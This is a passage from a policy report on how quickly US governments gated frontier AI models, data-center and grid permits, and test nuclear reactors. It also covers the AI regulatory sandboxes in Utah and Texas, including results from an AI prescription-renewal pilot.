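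Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. Because the partners get early access after the government does, the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

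Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### Eighteen days in June

| Date | Event | Days since Anthropic's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
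| June 12 | Commerce requires export licenses, and Anthropic takes both models offline | 3 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | 17 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the license requirement | 21 |
| July 9 | Public launch of GPT-5.6 | 30 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

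Officials then learned of a reported way around a Fable 5 safeguard. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank, reported that both models were offline by midnight.

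The implementation lag was therefore less than seven hours, because Anthropic only had to stop running a model on servers it controlled. Ukraine's drone makers and American shipyards needed months or years to use their new freedom because they had to build things.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave weakness, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

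### A letter to one company

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations let the bureau privately inform a single company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter relied on two existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a section of the 2018 act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power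 before.

An export rule could apply inside the United States because the regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Commerce did not need a new statute because Congress had delegated these powers eight years earlier. It did not need a rulemaking either, since the letter, like a waiver in reverse, imposed a license requirement on one company without notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

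Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific buyers, while this one covered foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards.

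On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that his letter did not mention Fable 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments that Lutnick cited as the basis for the decision:

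- Anthropic would proactively detect and report security risks.
- It would work with the government on release protocols for current and future models.
- It would disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's commitments in more detail. When a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, government testers will get access to it and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also promised to share information quickly about serious misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by taking the models offline.

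Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On June 26, it gave the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Next Web (2026) described this as the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list, with officials approving customers one by one.

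OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But in its announcement *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

The administration cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials and companies were negotiating access to powerful models case by case. The public launch came 13 days after the preview, according to the date in Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

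Two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models overnight, a request from the same government was hard to refuse. Kessler made the connection openly in July, when a congressman asked how officials could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He replied that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

### An unpublished framework

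The White House finished the review framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form,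 which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials would find these the hardest to control later, because nobody can recall the copies.

Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that developers of open models had also largely been left out of the framework's preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. The White House had still not released the framework a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

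The framework was still secret on October 13. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether reviews have become faster or more consistent since August. The best-documented review is still GPT-5.6's, which took place before the framework existed.

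### Speed and its price

Officials had good reasons to want a tool this fast. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and if the weakness was as serious as Sacks claimed, attackers could have done a lot of damage before even the quickest ordinary rulemaking was finished. A private letter also lets a company fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Quick action is easier to justify when officials can correct it quickly, and a Commerce spokesman pointed to the two weeks it had taken to reach a partial solution.

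Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected that a letter with no specific explanation of the danger did not meet that standard.

The secrecy also made it hard to rule out that officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were not only punishing Anthropic, although they threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties and only sent OpenAI a request.

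Members of Congress (2026) from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked him to lift them because defenders had also lost access to the models.

The sudden change caused problems for people outside the dispute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to the models and to check which foreign employees could use them. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argues that such volatility confuses investors and weakens cooperation with allies on safety.

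The legal basis was the weakest part of the government's case. A person abroad who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

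Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument a stretch, because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. It was also odd to base a worldwide ban on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries. The House members also asked whether Commerce had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

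An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on these questions.

Critics also doubt that such controls achieve much. Klare (2026) notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that other developers, including some in China, had or would soon have capabilities like those of Mythos. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That seems too strong for closed models, since Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint. But controlling release does not stop a company from developing a stronger model, and it does not restrict foreign models.

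### The durability of a gate without a statute

The license requirement lasted 18 days, less time than the FDA took in 2020 to reverse its loose policy on antibody tests. It was easy to remove because the official who had imposed it could withdraw it with another letter. Both sides also wanted it to end quickly. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry.

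The gate may have worked even though it was lifted quickly. Companies are supposed to get through a license requirement by meeting its conditions, and Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made commitments. The June 30 letter supports this interpretation because it cites the commitments and a new evaluation of the risk. However, a government giving in to industry pressure would probably have written a similar letter.

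The practice of waiting for clearance has outlasted the formal rule. OpenAI waited even though the executive order expressly requires no license, and Commerce can send another letter at any time. But this arrangement depends on companies believing that officials would act and that a court would let them. A ruling that remote access is not an export would remove much of the threat. A new president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. The stalled FRONTIER Act would put a similar power in statute, making it more durable.

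The June controls also provide little evidence about how long such a restriction would last under stronger pressure to lift it. The administration kept two American models from the public for less than three weeks, while Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products stayed available. It has not yet had to decide whether to keep a model offline for months at the risk of letting a Chinese competitor catch up.

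## Fast-tracked permits for data centers, power plants and reactors

AI also depends on buildings and electricity, which have their own gating rules. In 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centers and nuclear reactors, citing national security and America's lead in technology. The fastest result came in nuclear power, where a company started the first test reactor 377 days after the order calling for it. The rules for connecting data centers to the grid, which will probably matter more for AI in the next few years, have changed much less.

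### Four gates and how long they take

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as granting a permit or a large loan, before they take it. Environmental impact statements, the most thorough of these studies, took a median of just over two years among those finished in 2024. In June 2023 Congress limited these statements to two years and shorter assessments to one year, though agencies can extend both limits. A data center on private land can avoid NEPA if it needs no federal permit or money.

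A data center needs an air permit if it burns enough fuel on site, in gas turbines or backup diesel generators. State and local agencies issue most of these permits. For the largest polluters, the Clean Air Act requires a decision within a year of a complete application, but preparing the application can take months.

The utility and the regional grid operator must also study whether the network can carry the extra load. The customer may then have to wait for new lines or substations, so a connection can take from months to several years.

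A commercial nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and approval has usually taken several years, according to *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). Trump blames the commission for the industry's decline in his order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. But those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years to license and more than 11 to build, so faster licensing would have removed only a small part of the delay.

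### The data center order

Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, printed in Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power. It also covers the equipment they depend on, including chips, transformers, gas turbines and power lines. A project can qualify by size, by a commitment of at least $500 million, or because one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order gave agencies several tasks:

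- Within 10 days, they had to list existing "categorical exclusions," types of project that need no detailed NEPA study, that could help these projects.
- They were to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to change its air, water and waste rules to speed up permits.
- Wildlife agencies were to review ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project.
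- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments were to offer federal land.

The order relaxed few rules by itself, because a president cannot amend the Clean Air Act or overrule a county zoning board. Most of its instructions required a further decision by an agency, and they help most with projects on federal land or with federal money. The list of favored power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal but not wind or solar, which are often quicker to build.

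In September 2025 the EPA loosened one rule in practice by advising that a company could start building the non-emitting parts of a site before it had an air permit. Germany had similarly let companies start building its gas terminals before they had filed a complete application.

### Grid connection rules

In October 2025 the energy secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent body that regulates interstate power transmission, to write a rule on connecting large customers to the grid. He wanted it by April 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). The law lets him propose a rule to FERC but not dictate its decision. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that in April the commission only announced in an order that it intended to act.

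On June 18, FERC gave the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. They had to address five subjects, including faster studies, cost sharing, and data centers that build their own power plants. In its order to PJM, the country's largest grid operator, FERC (2026) suggested treating a new commercial or industrial customer as a large load if it would draw at least 50 MW at a single site.

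These orders did not change any operator's rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC also promised in a fact sheet to leave states their authority over where power plants go and what retail customers pay.

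Grid operators planning their own reforms could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026), a legal blog. The major operators filed their proposals on November 16, 151 days after the June orders and nearly 13 months after the energy secretary's request. PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

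FERC may not accept them. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Some regions have moved faster. FERC had already approved a quicker study process for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for data centers next to power plants.

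Connecting a data center to the grid is slow for physical as well as legal reasons. A government can waive competitive bidding and still get tanks for its army, but a grid operator that skips a connection study may overload a line or leave other customers paying for equipment that only the data center needs. Waiving the study would therefore save less time than it seems to, because someone would still have to find out what the network can carry.

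### Permits compared with equipment

Data center developers also wait for equipment, often for longer than they wait for permits.

| Item | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental impact statement | A little over 2 years | Median for 2024 |
| Air permit for a large polluter | Up to 1 year after a complete application | Legal limit |
| Grid study in PJM | 1 year | Proposal of November 2026 |
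| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years | Industry estimate, 2025 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 7 years | Industry estimates, 2025 |

A company can order equipment, apply for permits and request a grid connection at the same time, so the longest wait sets the opening date. If its turbine will arrive in four years, getting an air permit six months sooner won't let it open any earlier. Faster environmental reviews could still speed up long power lines and projects on federal land, where construction often cannot start until the review is finished.

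Permits matter more to companies that avoid the wait for equipment. In 2024 xAI powered its first data center in Memphis partly with mobile gas turbines, which it could get much faster than large ones. It ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary units were exempt. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site started up. The permit would have been the main delay if xAI had waited for it.

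Federal permitting orders don't control local decisions, which can stop a project that has all its federal permits. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centers in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper public notice.

States have also added requirements. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new customers that need 75 MW or more to pay for grid studies, disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state and accept power cuts during grid emergencies. These requirements may still speed up serious projects by discouraging developers from reserving grid capacity they will never use.

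### Emergency orders and permitting bills

The government can act much faster when the power plant already exists. On May 23, 2025, the energy secretary ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner planned to close it. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary require a plant to run in an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden increase in demand. There was no implementation lag because the plant only had to keep operating.

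These orders last up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew them. He first issued orders for two Indiana coal plants in December 2025, and in June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was keeping Indiana coal plants open. The Campbell plant's owner put the net cost of its orders at about $80 million through September 2025, which customers across the region have to pay. Michigan's attorney general challenged the plant's first order, arguing that there was no emergency. The owners had planned these closures years in advance, so "emergency" is an odd description, although rising demand from data centers was a real reason to reconsider.

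The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 by 221 to 196. The bill would narrow what agencies must study under NEPA and give opponents 150 days to sue. Days later, two leading Senate Democrats suspended talks on a similar bill because the administration had halted five offshore wind projects. They saw little point in agreeing to weaker environmental review if officials could still block the energy projects that Democrats wanted. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which Joe Manchin's permitting proposal had failed to get in 2022.

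In May 2025, the Supreme Court loosened NEPA without a new statute. In a case about a Utah railway, it told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study in an environmental review. Agencies can therefore write shorter reviews for all kinds of projects, not only those related to AI, with less fear of losing in court.

### How the Energy Department replaced the license

Trump signed two orders on reactor approvals on May 23, 2025. One directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. The other, Executive Order 14301, let some companies avoid the NRC for their first reactors (Federal Register, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, 2025).

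The Atomic Energy Act generally requires an NRC license to operate a reactor, but it exempts reactors that the Department of Energy sufficiently controls, including those "under contract with and for the account of" the department. A later law restored the license requirement for certain reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The order avoided this requirement by classifying the new reactors as research, on the grounds that they would test whether the technology worked at all and would not produce commercial power.

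With that finding, the department could authorize the reactors itself. It still had to review their safety, so the decision moved to another agency, which had instructions to get reactors built. The order directed the energy secretary to approve at least three, with the goal that each would reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. For each approved project, he had to assemble a team of officials who could approve or oppose it and who reported directly to him. He also had to use every available power to shorten or eliminate environmental reviews.

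A court could reasonably classify these reactors as either research or commercial demonstrations. When the first reactor succeeded, the Department of Energy announced that the test would inform the design and licensing of commercial reactors. Aalo Atomics, another participant, is designing its reactors to power AI data centers. Supporters can reply that almost any reactor experiment is useful to industry, and that none of these reactors sold electricity.

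### Five test reactors

| Reactor | Site | Program | Criticality | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program | June 4, 2026 | 377 |
| Valar Ward 250 | Emery County, Utah | Reactor Pilot Program | June 18, 2026 | 391 |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad | June 30, 2026 | 403 |
| Aalo-X | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program | July 4, 2026 | 407 |
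| Oklo Groves | Lockhart, Texas | Reactor Pilot Program | August 5, 2026 | 439 |

The dates are the department's. Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) gives June 22 for Valar's reactor.

The Department of Energy declared the president's goal met on July 1, after Deployable Energy's reactor became the third to reach criticality. But Deployable Energy was not among the ten companies in the pilot program. It belonged to the Launch Pad, which the department had created to offer the same route to other developers. The pilot's own third reactor, Aalo's, reached criticality at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). The order had also described a pilot outside the national laboratories, and by the deadline only Valar's reactor fit that description. Oklo's reactor, on private land, reached criticality later,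 according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

Despite these minor caveats, the program did what many in the industry had doubted was possible. Aalo reached criticality eight months after breaking ground, and Valar took nine months from an empty site. Deployable reported taking about 150 days from the start of its project. Faster approval made these schedules possible, but small reactors are also much quicker to build than large ones, and companies at the Idaho laboratory could use its staff and facilities.

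The first four reactors passed a zero-power test, in which the chain reaction sustains itself at such a low level that the reactor produces no electricity and almost no heat. The test checks whether the fuel and controls behave as the designers calculated. It cannot show whether the cooling system works at full power, how materials hold up after years of heat and radiation, or whether the reactor can make electricity at a competitive price. The department therefore overstated the result when it said the Antares test confirmed that the reactor "can operate safely".

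Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the program and write for the clean-energy group ClearPath, are more careful. They point out that scientists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942 with a pile of bricks, and that the new reactors are many steps from reliable commercial power. They see data and experience as the main products. A company that has built one small reactor will know more about its suppliers, its fuel and its own mistakes before it risks money on a commercial plant.

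Aalo plans a second reactor at its Idaho site that would produce 10 MW of electricity for a data center there in 2027. Even on schedule, it would supply only a tenth of the minimum size set in the data center order. Nuclear power at a scale that matters to AI will therefore arrive years after the first criticality.

### The commission's new deadlines

Commercial operation still requires an NRC license. Executive Order 14300 directed the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and for the continued operation of existing ones within a year. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect from applicants. It also gave the commission 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules.

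In March 2026, NRC officials told a public meeting that they were on target to meet the executive order's deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). At one point in 2026, the NRC had finalized five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. It proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing only that summer (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In September, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the work would continue well into 2027, which meant missing the deadline.

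Most of the rules have to go through notice and comment. The first major change to the reactor regulations took from April 2 to October 22, 2026, and drew 136 comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Moving the decision to another department produced a working test reactor sooner. The first one reached criticality 140 days before the NRC finalized the rule.

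That rule connects the two routes by letting a company cite the Energy Department's authorization as evidence that its design is safe. The president had wanted the NRC to review only new risks, not those the department had already addressed. Under the NRC's final text, the applicant must still show how the earlier authorization satisfies the commission's requirements and account for any changes in design, site or hazards. The time saved will depend on how closely the commercial plant resembles the test reactor.

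Two more changes followed within weeks:

- Hearings on disputed licenses, which often took years, should now take about one year, or six months in the simplest cases. They will begin while the NRC's staff is still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

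A separate licensing system for microreactors, proposed on May 1, was still not final in October.

### Safety and independence

The sharpest criticism of the pilot program concerns the Energy Department's safety rules. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders, cutting more than 750 pages, and shared the new versions with the companies without publishing them. The changes loosened requirements for security and groundwater protection and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official investigation. The department responded that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation without jeopardizing safety.

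Shorter rules are not necessarily weaker, and tiny reactors running at almost zero power are much less dangerous than a commercial plant. But outsiders could not check the department's claim while the new orders were secret. Five successful startups are also weak evidence of safety, because serious reactor accidents are rare even under poor rules.

Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. The order calls this model unscientific. Evidence on very low doses is uncertain, but most radiation protection agencies still use the model because nobody has established a safe threshold.

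The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by requiring it to send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, saying the commission still made its own regulatory decisions. He also said it would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it. However, the president's order allows the commission to pause the deadline only when the applicant is at fault.

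## Regulatory sandboxes and standing waivers for AI

Some of the fastest changes described so far, such as Truman's return to negotiated contracts in 1950, relied on powers that legislatures had granted years earlier. Utah and Texas have created a similar power for AI, and other governments have proposed one. Officials in the two states can waive rules for one company at a time, even when there is no war or pandemic. Because the legal authority, the procedure and usually a model contract already exist, nobody has to pass a law when a rule gets in the way. The remaining decision lag is the time officials need to review an application and negotiate the waiver's terms.

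### Applying for a waiver in Utah

Anyone with customers or intended customers in Utah can apply for regulatory relief if their product uses AI and a state rule hinders it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes eight steps for health care products. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and discusses it with the office. It then writes a full proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, which the office sends to outside reviewers with clinical and technical expertise. The office tries the product, looks for ways to make it fail, and reads the company's insurance policy and customer contract. The two sides then negotiate and sign an agreement.

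Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't grant a waiver unless the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's licensing division.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, an applicant must show that:

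- it has the technical skill to run the product responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations;
- the product offers substantial potential benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks;
- the size and length of the test suit the risks.

The relief can be a full exemption, a lower fine or extra time to fix a breach. It can apply to any state law or rule that might impede the use of AI. The 2026 amendments also let the office make agreements with courts, public schools, universities and local governments about their rules. The amendments raised the maximum length of an agreement from two years to three, in periods of up to 12 months.

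Companies send the office data every month. The office also expects a public report each quarter and an annual report by the end of the eleventh month. In the annual report, the company can ask for an extension or a permanent change in the law. The office must audit each company regularly. If the office ends an agreement, the ordinary rule applies again.

Few companies have been through this process. In 2024 and 2025 Utah signed agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. By late November 2026 the office listed five clinical pilots. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, Nolla Health treats acne, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy exercises. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide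 deck for the medical board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

### What Doctronic's pilot has found

Doctronic's agreement originally covered 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It passes complicated cases to a physician.

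A licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription, even when the AI makes the decision. Under the agreement, the licensing division cannot discipline that physician for relying on the system, as long as the physician acts only as the named prescriber and does not deal with the patient directly. The waiver therefore still requires a licensed physician but removes much of the work a license normally involves, so one physician could in principle be the named prescriber for thousands of decisions they never saw.

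In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information in the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal but the first physician wanted more information. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

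A second physician who reviewed the disputed renewals usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. This test is generous because only one of the two physicians has to agree with the AI. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. Officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

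In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported about three months after launch that no serious safety incidents had occurred. An outside team had found weaknesses in the system that deliberate misuse could exploit. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

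The sample is too small to rule out rare harms. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harm is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A clean record over 250 renewals would therefore rule out only rates above 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals, the number in the first two phases of the original plan, the limit would be 0.24%, which still allows up to 2,400 harmed patients in a million renewals. A physician also checked these cases, so they are even weaker evidence of what would happen without that check.

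The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised a related objection in a letter to the medical board. It argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems or treats some groups of patients worse, and opposed any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

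Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, criticized the contract for leaving Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. She also warned of "scope creep," in which a company makes large changes to an approved system and those changes get less scrutiny than the original did. The state later listed her among its advisers.

Some of the criticism led to changes. In May the office considered requiring access to patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and it later told the board that it had improved the requirements on records and clarified liability. It removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list. It also tightened the requirement for moving to the second phase, from 250 cases in total to 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, plus the office's approval. Doctronic had probably passed the old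 threshold by September.

Later agreements set numerical standards. Legion Health's system, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the two companies count disagreements the same way.

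In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla's acne system can start adults on certain creams and gels, but two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Doctronic's initial term ended that month, but the office still listed the company in late November, which suggests that it extended the agreement.

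### Programs in Texas, Washington and Europe

| Program | Who decides | Longest term | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State AI office and the relevant agency | 3 years | Operating |
| Texas | State technology agency and the relevant agency | 3 years, or longer for good cause | In force since January 2026 |
| US SANDBOX Act | White House science office and federal agencies | 10 years | Bill, not enacted |
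| EU AI Act | National authorities | Depends on the project | Member states have until August 2, 2027 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Undecided: central government or individual regulators | Undecided | Proposal |

Texas created its sandbox in the same 2025 law that set its general rules for AI. While a company is testing its product, the attorney general and state agencies cannot penalize the company for breaking a waived rule. The company reports every quarter. Texas cannot waive the law's own bans, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

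Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations. The agency responsible for a regulation would have 90 days to decide, and if it did not respond, it would be presumed to have no objection. Waivers would last two years, and companies could renew them four times. Congress would get a fast procedure for repealing regulations that the program had shown to be unnecessary. The bill would allow waivers of federal regulations, which Utah and Texas cannot waive, but not of requirements set by statute.

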